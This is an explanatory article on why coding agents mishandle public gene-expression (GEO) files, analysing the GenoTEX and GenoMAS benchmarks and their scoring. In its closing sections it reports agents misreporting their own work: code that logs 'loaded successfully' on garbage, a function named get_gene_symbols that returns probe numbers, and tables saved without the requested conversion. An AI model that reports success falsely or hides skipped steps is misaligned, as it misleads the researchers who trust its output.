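# Why general-purpose coding agents fail on public gene-expression data

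## What is in a public gene-expression file, and what must an agent do with it?

Public repositories hold free gene-expression measurements from hundreds of thousands of biological studies. A researcher who wants to know which genes behave differently in asthma can therefore start with data that other laboratories have already collected from patients. Before the statistical analysis, someone, usually a trained bioinformatician, has to turn each study's files into one clean table. Since 2024, research groups have been testing whether coding agents can do this instead. A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it and reads the output. Most developers build such agents for software work, where files tend to follow a published format more closely than public gene-expression files do, and where a failing test is more likely to expose a mistake.

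### What the measurements are

A cell expresses a gene by copying its DNA into RNA and, for many genes, making a protein from the RNA. A liver cell and a neuron carry the same genes but copy different sets of them, and disease can change how much RNA a cell makes from a gene. Researchers measure the amount of RNA from each gene in a tissue sample and treat that amount as the gene's expression level.

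One way to measure gene expression is with a microarray, a small chip with many thousands of spots. Each spot holds copies of a probe, a short DNA sequence that pairs with the RNA of a particular gene. The sample's RNA, or a copy of it, carries a fluorescent label, so a brighter spot means more RNA. The manufacturer gives every probe a code, such as 1007_s_at.

RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) reads the sequences of millions of RNA fragments without using probes. Software then matches each fragment to a position on a reference genome, and the raw measurement for each gene is the number of fragments that match it.

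Biologists compare results by gene symbol, the short standard name of a gene, such as TP53. Neither method produces gene symbols directly, so an analyst has to convert the output. Many genes also have older names and aliases, and two genes can share an alias. *GenoTEX* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests agents on this kind of analysis, uses a dictionary of synonyms to map every gene to its official symbol, with rules for aliases that fit more than one gene.

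### GEO and The Cancer Genome Atlas

The largest repository of such data is the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), which the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs. GEO's 2024 update paper reports over 200,000 studies and 6.5 million samples. A later, undated NCBI listing shows 7,708,604 samples.

NCBI's *GEO Overview* describes three kinds of record that submitters supply. A Platform record (accession prefix GPL) describes the array or sequencer, a Sample record (GSM) covers one biological sample, and a Series record (GSE) groups the samples of one study. GEO staff also rebuild some studies into curated DataSets, in which the samples are comparable and the values have a common basis, but NCBI reports a backlog. Davis writes in *Understanding GEO data formats*, a guide to the GEOquery software package, that new submissions no longer get a DataSet. Most studies are therefore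 available only in the submitter's version.

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large US collection of tumor data, is much easier to work with. Liu and colleagues took its files from Xena, a data platform at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The expression and clinical tables there have a uniform format across 36 cancer types, and both use the same patient identifiers, so code that works for one cancer mostly works for the next. The analyst still has to make a few choices. For example, the clinical file may have several columns that could hold a patient's age, and the analyst has to pick one with sensible values and few gaps.

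TCGA was a single program with common procedures, whereas GEO archives data from thousands of laboratories that have no common way of describing patients.

### A toy series matrix file

For most microarray studies, the natural starting point is the series matrix file, a text file with notes at the top and the expression table underneath. The example below uses made-up numbers for three invented people, but the probe codes are real ones from the manufacturer Affymetrix. A real file has tabs where this one has spaces.

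```
!Series_title                "Airway biopsies in asthma"
!Series_summary              "We compared patients with asthma (AS) and healthy volunteers (HV)."
!Sample_geo_accession        "GSM01"        "GSM02"       "GSM03"
!Sample_characteristics_ch1  "group: AS"    "group: HV"   "group: AS"
!Sample_characteristics_ch1  "age: 34y"     "age: 51y"    "Sex: female"
!Sample_characteristics_ch1  "Sex: female"  "Sex: male"   ""
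!series_matrix_table_begin
"ID_REF"                     "GSM01"        "GSM02"       "GSM03"
"1007_s_at"                  8.1            7.9           8.4
"207169_x_at"                7.7            7.5           7.8
"1053_at"                    6.2            6.5           6.0
!series_matrix_table_end
```

The two "!Series_" lines describe the whole study. Real files have many more, including one for the overall design. Each "!Sample_" line has one cell per sample, always in the same order, so the second cell always belongs to GSM02.

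The rows that begin "!Sample_characteristics_ch1" hold the clinical notes. ("ch1" means channel 1, a label left over from arrays that measured two samples at once in two colors.) Each cell is free text with a key, a colon and a value, and the submitter chooses the wording of both. In the toy file, the word "asthma" never appears in a sample's notes, so a reader has to connect "AS" with the summary two lines above. The third patient has no recorded age, so that patient's sex is in the row where the others have an age. Code that treats the fifth line as "the age row" will read the wrong value for that patient. The same shift occurs in real GEO files.

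The begin marker separates the notes from the measurements. The next line is the header of the expression table, where ID_REF labels the column of probe identifiers and the sample accessions label the columns of values. Each row below the header holds one probe, and the end marker closes the table. A real array has tens of thousands of probe rows.

This file contains no gene names. To get them, the analyst needs the SOFT file, which Davis describes as GEO's complete record of a study. It is also plain text, with metadata lines that begin with "!", "^" or "#" and markers at the beginning and end of each table. One of those tables is the platform's annotation, which links each probe to a gene. For the toy study, it would pair 1007_s_at with "DDR1 /// MIR4640", 207169_x_at with "DDR1" and 1053_at with "RFC2". Depending on the manufacturer, the column that holds the symbols may be called "Gene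 Symbol", "GENE_SYMBOL" or "gene_assignment", and the last of these mixes symbols with accession numbers and descriptions. SOFT files can also be very large, and Davis says the series matrix format is orders of magnitude faster to read.

This toy example leaves out two complications. First, a single study may use several platforms, each with its own expression table, so Davis's package returns a list instead of a single table. Second, submitters usually attach RNA-seq counts as supplementary files, whose format GEO does not constrain. The series matrix file then contains notes but no measurements, so an agent can parse it perfectly and still get no data.

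Existing software can do part of this work. GEOquery, a package for the statistical language R, reads the series matrix and SOFT formats and returns the table with its sample notes. By design, it does not interpret supplementary files. It also does not interpret abbreviations such as "AS" for asthma.

### From the files to one table

The goal is a single table with a row for each sample and columns for the trait, age, sex and every gene. Liu and colleagues wrote guidelines for the nine bioinformaticians who cleaned the reference data in their benchmark, and for GEO studies the work comes down to these operations:

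1. Find the expression table. The code skips everything up to the begin marker, reads the ID_REF row as the header and stops at the end marker. Someone also has to check in the notes that the numbers are gene expression at all, since GEO holds microRNA and DNA methylation data in the same kind of file.
2. Map probes to genes. The code takes the annotation table from the SOFT file, finds the right two columns and replaces probe codes with gene symbols. If a probe belongs to two genes, both genes receive its value. If a gene has several probes, the code averages them. A second pass brings outdated names to the official symbol, drops whatever it cannot match and averages any duplicates that result.
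3. Encode the trait, age and sex. For each of these the analyst decides whether the study recorded it, which row and key hold it, and whether it should become a yes-or-no value or a number. Then the analyst writes a small function that turns "group: AS" into 1 and "age: 34y" into 34.
4. Join the two halves on the sample IDs. The expression table has samples as columns, so it must first be turned on its side.
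5. Handle missing values. The guidelines drop a sample if its trait is unknown or if more than 20% of its gene values are missing, and fill any other gap in the expression data with a mean.

For the toy study, with 1 for asthma and 1 for male, the result looks like this:

| Sample | Asthma | Age | Sex | DDR1 | MIR4640 | RFC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM01 | 1 | 34 | 0 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
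| GSM02 | 0 | 51 | 1 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| GSM03 | 1 | | 0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

DDR1 has the average of two probes, and MIR4640 has the value of the one probe that it shares with DDR1.

Small mistakes in these steps can leave the table looking fine. Affymetrix separates gene names with three slashes. Code that splits "DDR1 /// MIR4640" at every pair of slashes gets a second name that begins with a slash, and since no gene has that name, the next pass drops it. Similarly, "female" contains "male", so a function that returns 1 for male whenever the cell contains "male" will code all three participants as male. Python reports no error in either case.

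Finding the table is mechanical once one knows about the markers, and the same code works for many studies. Encoding the trait starts over with each study, because it depends on the submitter's vocabulary and often on the summary's description of how the samples were collected. This is part of why Liu and colleagues' bioinformaticians wrote an average of 261 lines of code per dataset.

An agent should sometimes produce no table for a study. Liu and colleagues collected 911 cohorts, each made up of one study's samples with their expression values and clinical notes. Only 467 were relevant, and the bioinformaticians successfully cleaned 448. An agent that produces a tidy file for every study it receives has therefore made mistakes, even if its code ran without errors.

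### Why the notes are irregular

GEO has submission formats and metadata standards, but Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues (2026), in *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, call them "intentionally flexible and not strictly enforced". They explain that strict rules would put a greater burden on the people who submit data. The group curates GEO studies for a database called Gemma, and reports that this flexibility leads to missing or ambiguous information, typing errors, and records that disagree with the published article.

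GEO was designed this way from the start. The abstract of its original paper, *Gene Expression Omnibus*, describes it as a central hub for distributing data that complements in-house databases, whose coherent data sets suit a particular method of analysis. NCBI's handbook calls the submitted records "very heterogeneous" in style, content and level of detail. Stricter rules would make the data easier to analyze, but the repository might well hold fewer studies.

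Public gene-expression studies often omit basic information about their samples. *The systematic assessment of completeness of public metadata accompanying omics studies* (Huang, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) checked 253 GEO studies, with 164,909 samples, for six attributes: organism, tissue, age, sex, strain (for animals and plants) and race, ethnicity or ancestry (for humans). On average, 74.8% of the attributes were available in the repository, the published article or both, but only 11.5% of the studies had all of them. The repository alone contained 62.0%, which is the relevant figure for an agent that receives the GEO files without the article.

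The averages overstate how complete the human data are, because they include organism, which every study reported. Among the human studies, 49.4% gave the participants' sex and 48.9% their age. Reporting also varied widely by disease, with the availability of information on sex at 75.9% in the cardiovascular studies and 10.8% in the multiple sclerosis studies. Reporting has improved, especially since 2018, but people still reuse the older studies in the archive.

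Another finding was that about half of the human samples with information on age, sex or ancestry had it only as a summary of the whole study. No code can recover a patient's age from a group average, so in these cases the correct table, with one row per sample, has no age column. An agent that adds one, perhaps by giving every patient the average, has made up data.

Huang and colleagues also ran an automated check on a much larger set of 61,950 GEO studies with 2,168,620 samples, and found 63.2% of the attributes. This overall figure agrees well with the one from the smaller set. The percentages for humans in the large set are harder to trust, because the paper counts only 48,871 samples in that set as human, while the human cohorts in GenoTEX, a far smaller collection, contain 152,415.

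These figures probably understate the difficulty. Huang and colleagues checked only whether an attribute was present, not whether it was correct, so a mistyped age counts as a success. Their six attributes also leave out the disease or other trait, which any analysis of gene-trait links needs. A study of asthma will nearly always record who has asthma in some form, but a program that searches for the word "asthma" will miss a label such as "group: AS", even though the metadata is complete.

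### Coding agents and their harnesses

A person or a language model could read the twelve lines of the toy file and type out the answer. Real studies are too large for that. A cleaned table with GenoTEX's average of 167 samples and about 18,500 genes has about three million values. The model therefore has to write code to process the data, and it sees only the parts of the file that the code prints.

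The agent works in a loop. The model writes a few lines of code that print the top of the file. A program runs them and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next piece of code. That piece might list every distinct value in the characteristics rows. Liu and colleagues recommend in their guidelines making such a list early, because it condenses the notes on hundreds of patients into something short enough to read. If the code crashes, the program sends the error message to the model, which tries again.

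The harness is the program around the model. It gives the model tools, instructions and memory, and sets rules for when to retry and when to give up. The same model can run in very different harnesses. One may offer little more than a place to run code, while another breaks the task into fixed steps, supplies tested functions for reading GEO files and has a second model review each piece of code. An agent's failure may come from the model or the harness, and testing only one combination of the two cannot show which.

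General-purpose agents have harnesses that are not designed for any particular subject. Anthropic's Claude Code works in a programmer's terminal, and Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Microsoft's AutoGen is a framework in which several agents exchange messages to solve a task. MetaGPT also uses several agents and gives them the roles of a software company, such as product manager and engineer. Liu and colleagues thought this focus on software engineering was part of the reason MetaGPT could not produce working code for GEO files in their early trials.

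Biomedical agents start from the same kind of language model and add knowledge of the field through the harness. Biomni, developed by researchers at Stanford University, comes with a large collection of biological software, databases and tools. The boundary between general-purpose and biomedical agents is not sharp, because giving Claude Code a page of instructions on series matrix files and a function that reads them already makes it somewhat more specialized.

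Both kinds rely on the loop to correct mistakes, but the loop responds mainly to errors that the computer can detect. If the code reads the notes as the expression table, it will often crash, and the model gets another attempt. But code that wrongly records GSM01 as a man can run to the end and save its file without raising an error.

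## How is the cleaned dataset scored, and which step loses the most accuracy?

An agent can save a tidy table that is wrong, so its table has to be compared with a correct one. For GenoTEX, Liu and colleagues had bioinformaticians produce a correct table for each usable study and a reference list of genes for each research question. Comparisons with these references show that agents lose most of their accuracy before the statistical analysis begins. Scores for the intermediate tables suggest that agents do worst on the clinical part, which holds each patient's trait, age and sex.

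### The problems and the reference answers

GenoTEX contains 1,384 problems about 132 traits. Most traits are diseases, though a few are characteristics such as height or bone density. Each trait has one basic problem, which is to find the genes whose expression is linked to that trait. The other 1,252 problems add a condition. *GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025), a paper on an agent system of the same name, reports that the condition is age in 130 problems, sex in 121 and a second trait in 1,001. In a problem with a second trait, the task might be to find the genes linked to asthma after accounting for obesity.

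Often no single study has recorded both traits, and the prescribed method then uses two. The analyst uses the obesity study to fit a model that predicts obesity from gene expression, then applies the model to the asthma study to estimate who is obese. A mistake in either cleaned table can make the answer wrong. Each trait is also the main subject of about ten problems, so one badly encoded study may lower the score on all ten.

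The benchmark has 911 datasets (913 by the GenoMAS paper's count). For those from GEO, Liu and colleagues selected human studies from 2010 to 2025 with 30 to 10,000 samples and a series matrix file of 0.1 to 100 megabytes, taking at most ten studies per trait. The minimum file size should exclude most files that contain notes but no measurements, so the benchmark is probably somewhat easier than GEO as a whole.

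To create the reference answers, a computational biologist and a doctoral student first wrote example code for two traits. They turned it into guidelines, which they refined while working through 193 more problems. The nine bioinformaticians then analyzed the full set over 20 weeks, submitting code and results weekly. When an unusual file led to a change in the guidelines, they updated their earlier work.

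Two bioinformaticians independently analyzed each trait. An experienced researcher read both versions, kept the better one and improved it. The improved version provides the reference dataset for each study and the reference gene list for each problem.

### Comparing two tables

The benchmark compares an agent's table with the reference dataset in three ways. Two use Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items that appear in at least one.

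- Attribute Jaccard (AJ) is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of column names. It falls if the agent misses a gene or adds an age column that the reference lacks.
- Sample Jaccard (SJ) is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of sample IDs. It falls if the agent drops patients whom the bioinformaticians kept, or keeps patients whom they dropped.
- The average correlation covers the values. For every column that appears in both tables, the benchmark computes the Pearson correlation between the agent's values and the reference values across the shared samples, and then averages over the columns. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of values rise and fall together exactly, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that they move in exactly opposite directions.

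Composite Similarity Correlation (CSC) is the product of the three:

CSC = AJ × SJ × average correlation

Take the toy asthma study again. Its reference dataset has three samples and six columns: asthma, age, sex, DDR1, MIR4640 and RFC2. Suppose an agent splits the gene names incorrectly and loses MIR4640, drops the third patient because she has no recorded age, and codes both remaining people as male. Everything else is correct. Then:

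- AJ = 5/6 = 0.83
- SJ = 2/3 = 0.67
- average correlation = 1
- CSC = 0.83 × 0.67 × 1 = 0.56

The mistake about sex doesn't lower the score here. A correlation is undefined for a column whose values are all the same, and Liu-Hy's *GenoTEX / eval.py*, the benchmark's published scoring script, leaves such columns out of the average. If the agent also swapped the codes for asthma and healthy, the correlation for that column would be −1. The average over the four remaining columns would drop to 0.5, and CSC to 0.28.

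Pearson correlation can also stay high despite errors that matter in practice. An age column in months correlates perfectly with one in years. If the reference codes healthy people as 0 and all patients as 1, while the agent codes healthy people, mild cases and severe cases as 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is still 0.87 when the three groups are the same size.

If the agent saved no table for a study, the published scoring script skips that study instead of giving it a zero, which raises the average score of an agent that often crashes. The published results probably did count missing tables as zeros. In one test, Liu and colleagues removed the reviewing agent from GenoAgent, the multi-agent system they released with the benchmark. Its final tables then averaged 35.18% for AJ, 35.06% for SJ and 32.73% for CSC. If every table had scored about 35% on both AJ and SJ, CSC could not have exceeded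 about 12%. The figures make more sense if roughly a third of the tables were nearly right and the others scored zero.

### A wrong trait barely changes the final table's score

The benchmark scores three tables for each study: the gene data, the trait data (trait, age and sex) and the linked table that joins them. These are the average CSC scores for GenoAgent and for its successor, GenoMAS:

| System | Gene data | Trait data | Linked table |
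|---|---|---|---|
| GenoAgent | 80.63% | 32.28% | 79.71% |
| GenoMAS | 91.15% | 32.61% | 89.13% |

Both systems did far worse on the trait data than on the gene data, yet they scored almost as high on the linked table as on the gene data alone, because every column has the same weight. A reference dataset has 18,530 gene columns on average and at most three clinical ones. Suppose an agent gets every gene value right but codes every patient as healthy and every healthy person as a patient. One column out of 18,533 then has a correlation of −1 and the others have 1, so the average correlation is 0.9999 and the linked CSC is 99.99%. A table without the trait, age and sex columns couldn't be used to study a disease, but it would still score 99.98%.

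Trait errors lower the linked score when they remove samples. If the agent's conversion function returns no value for a third of the patients, the guidelines' rule on unknown traits removes them from the linked table, so the table's CSC can be at most 67%. A function that gives every patient a value, even a wrong one, avoids this penalty.

The linked score is therefore a poor measure of progress. It rose by more than nine points from GenoAgent to GenoMAS, while the trait score rose by a third of a point. Nearly all of the improvement was in the gene data. We cannot tell from these scores what caused it, because the two systems ran on different language models.

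The trait score, a CSC of 32.61%, also does not mean that a third of the patients have the correct label. With so few columns, small disagreements lower the score a lot. If the reference contains trait, age and sex and the agent finds only the trait, AJ is 1/3, so CSC is 33% even if the trait column is perfect. For GenoAgent, Liu and colleagues report an average AJ of 46.81% and an average SJ of 63.71% on the trait data. Since a table's CSC cannot be higher than its AJ, mismatched columns alone would have kept the average CSC below 47%. Some of those mismatches may concern age or sex rather than the disease. The score shows that agents handle the clinical notes badly, but not how often they get the disease label wrong.

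### Comparing gene lists

After cleaning the data, the agent runs a regression, a statistical model that predicts the trait from the gene columns. The guidelines use Lasso, a regression that gives most genes a coefficient of exactly zero, and the genes with nonzero coefficients form the list. If the data seem to come from several groups, the guidelines call for a linear mixed model instead, which tests the genes one at a time while accounting for the groups. A reference list has 359 genes on average.

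The benchmark then compares the agent's list with the reference list. Precision is the share of the agent's genes that are in the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference genes that the agent found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference has 400 genes and the agent lists 300, of which 200 match, precision is 67%, recall is 50% and F1 is 57%.

A trait error that hardly affects the linked CSC can ruin this list, because the regression predicts the trait column. If that column records something other than the disease, the regression finds genes for that instead, however good the gene data are. An exception is swapping 0 and 1 for every patient, which gives Lasso the same genes with the signs of their coefficients reversed. F1 compares only the gene names, so an agent could get a perfect score while reporting the wrong direction for every gene.

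The F1 scores in the two papers are not directly comparable because the papers treat failed runs differently. The GenoMAS paper scores a problem as zero if the code fails. The GenoTEX paper seems to have left such problems out, since it reports an F1 of 30.73% for GenoAgent with DeepSeek R1, whose code succeeded on only 9.04% of problems. If failures had counted as zero, the average F1 could not have been above 9.04%.

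### Starting from data that experts have cleaned

To find which step loses the most accuracy, Liu and colleagues tested agents for the GenoMAS paper both on the full task, starting from the raw files, and on the statistics alone, using tables that the bioinformaticians had cleaned. Three systems have scores for both tests: GenoMAS and GenoAgent, which split the work among agents with different roles, and the biomedical agent Biomni.

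| System | F1 from raw files | F1 from expert-cleaned data | Difference in points | Success rate from raw files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenoMAS | 60.48% | 95.26% | 34.8 | 98.78% |
| GenoAgent | 43.63% | 93.83% | 50.2 | 86.12% |
| Biomni | 14.82% | 89.23% | 74.4 | 53.66% |

With clean data, all three come close to the reference list, and the best and worst are only six points apart, compared with 46 when they start from the raw files. GenoMAS scores about 5 points below perfect when it only does the statistics, and loses another 35 when it also has to prepare the data.

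Crashes explain only part of the difference. When Biomni started from raw files, its code failed on nearly half of the problems, and each failure counted as zero. But dividing its F1 by its success rate gives an average of only about 28% on the problems it finished. Crashes hardly affect GenoMAS, which saved a result for nearly every problem, but those results still average only 61%.

General-purpose coding agents can also do the statistics when somebody else has prepared the table. On the expert-cleaned data, MetaGPT reached an F1 of 87.46% and AutoGen 86.38%. In preliminary trials with the same language model, however, neither produced a complete and valid table from raw GEO files.

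Comparing the raw-file and clean-data scores for o3 and DeepSeek R1 does not isolate the effect of cleaning, because the harness changes together with the data. OpenAI's o3 has an F1 of 45.53% from raw files and 80.57% from clean data, and DeepSeek R1 has 13.45% and 73.65%. The raw-file scores are for the whole GenoMAS system with o3 or DeepSeek R1 in every role, while the clean-data scores are for the models as baselines separate from GenoMAS.

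GenoAgent's pair of scores may have a similar problem. The GenoTEX and GenoMAS papers report the same precision, recall and F1 for it on clean data, to two decimal places, even though the GenoTEX paper tested older language models. The GenoMAS paper may have reused the earlier figures. It also reports an average F1 of 95.26% for GenoMAS on clean data, which is slightly too high given the average precision of 97.14% and average recall of 92.87%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which cannot exceed their ordinary mean, so the average F1 should be at most 95.0%. Liu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and give no confidence intervals for these tests. These problems are too small to cast doubt on a gap of 35 points, but differences of a point or two between systems mean little.

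"Preparing the data" also includes choosing which study to analyze, and some of the loss may come from that choice. For a problem about one trait, the guidelines call for the largest usable study, and a study is usable only if it has both gene expression and the trait. If the agent misjudges whether a study recorded the trait, it can end up analyzing a different study, which may well produce a different list of genes. GenoAgent had an F1 of 87.32% at deciding which studies were usable and chose the same study or pair of studies as the reference on 80.25% of problems.

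The evidence that the trait data cause most of the loss is good but indirect, because the test with expert-cleaned data replaces the gene data, the trait data and the decisions about which studies are usable all at once. A direct test would give the agent the experts' trait column and let it prepare everything else. This would probably recover much of the lost accuracy, because the trait scores are low and the regression depends on that one column.

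Prediction accuracy, a common check, would not have revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues also measured how well each agent's regression predicted yes-or-no traits in patients not used to fit it. GenoMAS was right 86.25% of the time when it started from raw files and 88.37% with expert-cleaned data, a difference of only two points, compared with 35 for F1. These patients come from the dataset that the agent selected, and Liu-Hy reads the accuracy from the agent's own results file. If the agent has mislabeled the patients, its model is scored as correct when it predicts the wrong labels.

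### How good is the human score?

The GenoTEX paper reports an F1 of 70.51% for human experts, and the GenoMAS paper reports 71.63%. Measured against the second figure, GenoMAS reaches 84% of human performance. Liu and colleagues calculated the human score from the two analyses used to make the reference, not from a bioinformatician who took the same test. They compared each analysis with the final reference and averaged the results.

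The reference is one of the two analyses with a researcher's improvements added. Half of the human score therefore comes from comparing an analysis with an edited copy of itself, which probably makes the score too high. The paper does not report the two scores separately, but we can illustrate the effect. If the chosen analysis had needed no changes, it would score 100%, and the other would score about 41% to give the average of 70.51%. If the improvements had brought the chosen analysis down to 90%, the other would score about 51%. These examples suggest that an independent bioinformatician might agree with the reference less often than GenoMAS does. The GenoMAS paper calls the reference a "consensus ground truth", which does not fit well with the GenoTEX paper's account of a researcher who picked one version and refined it.

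One of the two figures Liu and colleagues use to defend the benchmark's quality is an F1 of 94.73% for agreement between the two bioinformaticians on which studies are usable (dataset filtering). This is a fairer measurement because it compares their two versions directly. It shows that trained people following the same guidelines mostly agree on whether a study has the necessary data, but not that they would turn the notes into the same numbers. The paper reports no human CSC for the trait data, so we do not know how close to 100% a careful person would get, or how much of the agents' shortfall comes from notes that can be read in several ways.

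The second figure is a human AUROC of 0.89, or 0.90 in the GenoMAS paper. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen reference gene ranks above a randomly chosen gene outside the reference list. Guessing gives 0.5. The GenoTEX paper treats AUROC as the main measure for gene lists and interprets 0.89 as high consistency.

AUROC can stay high despite many wrong genes when the lists are short and the number of possible genes is large. The main calculation, in *Liu-Hy/GenoTEX/utils/metrics.py*, ties all the genes that an analysis did not select at zero. For example, a list with 305 of the 359 reference genes and 112 wrong ones has a precision of 73% and, ignoring the order within the list, an AUROC of about 0.92. With 305 wrong genes, precision falls to 50%, but AUROC is still about 0.92 because 305 is less than 2% of the roughly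 18,000 genes outside the reference list.

In practice, the result is usually close to the midpoint between recall and 1. GenoAgent with OpenAI's o1 has a recall of 50.33%, which predicts an AUROC of 0.75, and the paper reports 0.74. The human recall of 85.41% predicts 0.93, a little above the reported 0.89. The human AUROC therefore mainly tells us that the two analyses found most of the reference genes, and one of those analyses had supplied them. (By default, the published code uses a cruder approximation that ignores missed genes altogether. The papers' figures do not fit that version, which could not give the score of 0.49 that they report for random guesses.)

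No one knows the true list of genes for most of these problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only laboratory experiments or clinical trials could confirm a gene's importance. They also write that the list depends on how an analyst encodes a study's features, and that there are often several reasonable encodings. Some of the reference labels for single studies are disputable. The F1 score therefore measures agreement with one prescribed pipeline as one team applied it.

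The choice of statistical method strongly affects this agreement. GenoMAS scores 95.26% on the expert-cleaned data, but only 69.64% without correcting for batch effects, which are differences between groups of samples caused by how or when a laboratory processed them. A fixed script that runs basic Lasso on the expert-cleaned data scores 14.03%. Some of these lost points reflect worse science, since correcting for batch effects is good practice. But a competent analyst who chose another sound method could also get a different list and a low score.

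The GenoMAS paper includes one comparison with outside knowledge. For the 132 problems without a condition, Liu and colleagues checked the system's genes against the Open Targets Platform, a database of known links between genes and diseases. Known disease genes were concentrated toward the top of the ranking, with an enrichment score of 0.53 and a false discovery rate of 16%, which they call moderate agreement. This is some evidence that the lists reflect real biology, but it is much weaker than the evidence that GenoMAS can reproduce the benchmark's own statistical pipeline when it gets clean data.

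## Why do agents misread the expression table?

GenoMAS scores over 90% on the gene data, but earlier agents had serious trouble with the expression table. The systems that Liu and colleagues tried while building GenoTEX could not load the file. About a year later, general-purpose agents could load it, but several of them saved tables with the manufacturer's probe numbers instead of gene names.

### The first systems could not load the file

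In the early trial, Liu and colleagues tested three existing systems on 50 of the benchmark's problems. The systems were MetaGPT, OpenAI's 2024 language model GPT-4o, and CodeAct, an agent that works by writing and running Python code. Each system was tested with general instructions, then with the detailed instructions the team had written for GenoAgent, and finally with those instructions plus all the library functions GenoAgent needs.

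No system wrote working preprocessing code for GEO files, regardless of how much help it had. The code often failed at the first step, extracting the expression table from the surrounding text. Even after Liu and colleagues corrected the loading code by hand, the systems could not encode the trait.

MetaGPT misread the expression table because its loading code calls read_csv, a function from the Python table library pandas, with only the file's location. By default, read_csv makes three assumptions that are wrong for a series matrix file: that the first line contains the column names, that commas separate the columns, and that every later line is a row of data.

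On the 12-line toy file about asthma, the call would work through the lines like this:

- Line 1 is the study's title. pandas takes it as the header and, since the line has no comma, expects a table with one column. The name of that column is the whole line, beginning with "!Series_title".
- Lines 2 to 6 hold the summary, the sample accessions and the clinical notes. Each becomes a row with a single cell. The tabs that separate the patients stay inside the cell as ordinary characters.
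- Line 7 is the begin marker, which means nothing to pandas and becomes another row.
- Line 8 has the real column names, from ID_REF to GSM03. pandas already has a header, so this line becomes data.
- Lines 9 to 11 hold the measurements. Each row of numbers turns into one piece of text.
- Line 12, the end marker, becomes the last row.

The result has 11 rows, one column and no usable numbers. pandas raises no error, and MetaGPT's code would log that the data had "loaded successfully".

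A real file would usually cause a crash, because its summary is typically a paragraph of prose several lines down, and each comma in it starts a new column. If the earlier lines have one column and the summary has four, pandas stops with a message such as "Expected 1 fields in line 7, saw 4". Changing the separator from a comma to a tab isn't enough to fix this. In the toy file, the title line would then have two columns and the line of sample accessions four, so pandas would stop at line 3.

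MetaGPT also made such a crash harder to repair. It put the call inside a block that catches every error, logs the message and carries on. The function then returns nothing, and the program fails later, when other code tries to use the missing table. That later error message is about the missing table, not commas or columns, so an agent that corrects its code by reading error messages would have to go back to the log to find the real cause.

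The loader has separate functions for clinical and genetic data, and each reads a separate file. This would suit the TCGA files, but a series matrix file contains both the clinical notes and the measurements.

### Six agents, three cohorts, two prompts

For the 2025 GenoMAS paper, Liu and colleagues tested six agents on GEO files. Five were general-purpose agents (AutoGen, MetaGPT, Claude Code, Cursor and the commercial multi-agent system Manus), and the sixth was Biomni, a biomedical agent. The tests used three cohorts for the trait hypertension. GSE77627 has liver samples from a study of high blood pressure in the vein that supplies the liver, while GSE117261 and GSE256539 are studies of high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Human bioinformaticians and GenoMAS had both cleaned all three cohorts successfully, so the data contained the necessary information.

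Each agent worked under two prompts. The general prompt described the table the agent should produce, with one row per sample and columns for the trait, age, sex and genes. It asked for "gene symbols as column names". The detailed prompt added GenoMAS's guidelines and step-by-step instructions, including those for converting probes to genes. It also allowed the agent to skip steps and choose their order.

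The paper illustrates each agent's failures with code from one or two of the cohorts, and all the examples concern one trait. They show what can go wrong, but not how often. The comparison also favors GenoMAS, because Liu and colleagues developed it and chose cohorts that it had already handled.

In the October 2026 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues removed the code examples from AutoGen and MetaGPT because they had no auditable traces of those runs. The AutoGen code from the earlier version still helps explain how a mistake happens, but it is weak evidence about what AutoGen did.

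### Two ways to find the table

Several of these agents could find the expression table. The printed AutoGen code does it in one line:

```
pd.read_csv(matrix_file, sep='\t', comment='!')
```

This makes pandas split columns at tabs and ignore any line that begins with an exclamation mark. On the toy file, pandas skips the first seven lines, uses the ID_REF line as the header and reads the three probes. It also skips the end marker, which begins with an exclamation mark. The resulting table is correct but lacks the clinical notes, so the code has to read the file again to get them.

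Manus wrote code that finds the begin marker and reads from there. This follows the format more closely and is a little safer than using pandas' comment setting, which discards the rest of a line after any exclamation mark, even one in the middle.

But the code that Liu and colleagues print for Manus has no instruction to stop at the end marker. If pandas reads everything below the begin marker of the toy file, the table gains a fourth "probe" called "!series_matrix_table_end", with no value for any patient. If the code then converts probes to genes, the extra row matches no gene and drops out. If the code keeps the probes and turns the table on its side so that each row is a patient, the extra row becomes a column that is empty for every patient. The pandas command dropna, which people often use to clean tables, removes every row that has a missing value, so it would then delete all the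 patients.

GEOquery and MATLAB can both read the format, so an agent does not have to write its own parser. In MathWorks' *Working with GEO Series Data*, one function call splits the file for study GSE5847 into notes and a table of 22,283 probes by 95 samples.

### Probe numbers in place of genes

Agents also failed on GSE117261, a cohort measured with an Affymetrix microarray whose probe identifiers are plain numbers, such as 7892501. According to Liu and colleagues, Claude Code, Cursor, Manus and AutoGen all produced tables with these numbers as column names.

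Under both prompts, Claude Code saved a table labeled with probe numbers instead of gene symbols. Its code transposes the expression table, joins it to the sample notes and saves the result. Just before saving, it prints the first ten column names. Unless the sample notes filled all ten, the output included some probe numbers, so the model could have seen that these columns were not the gene symbols the prompt had asked for.

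Cursor wrote a function named get_gene_symbols that returns probe numbers. A comment in the function explains that converting them "would require additional annotation files", and the code prints a message that the mapping is "not available". But the annotation was in the study's SOFT file, which Liu and colleagues required, along with a series matrix file, for every GEO study in the benchmark. Anyone can also download the annotation from GEO. The model identified the missing step in its comment, but the function's name makes the omission easy to overlook, because someone skimming the program will see a call to get_gene_symbols and may assume that the conversion has happened.

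In the AutoGen example, a planning agent divides the work into five tasks: load the file, extract the sample notes, extract the expression values, merge the two and save the result. The agent that writes the code follows this plan, which doesn't include converting probes to genes.

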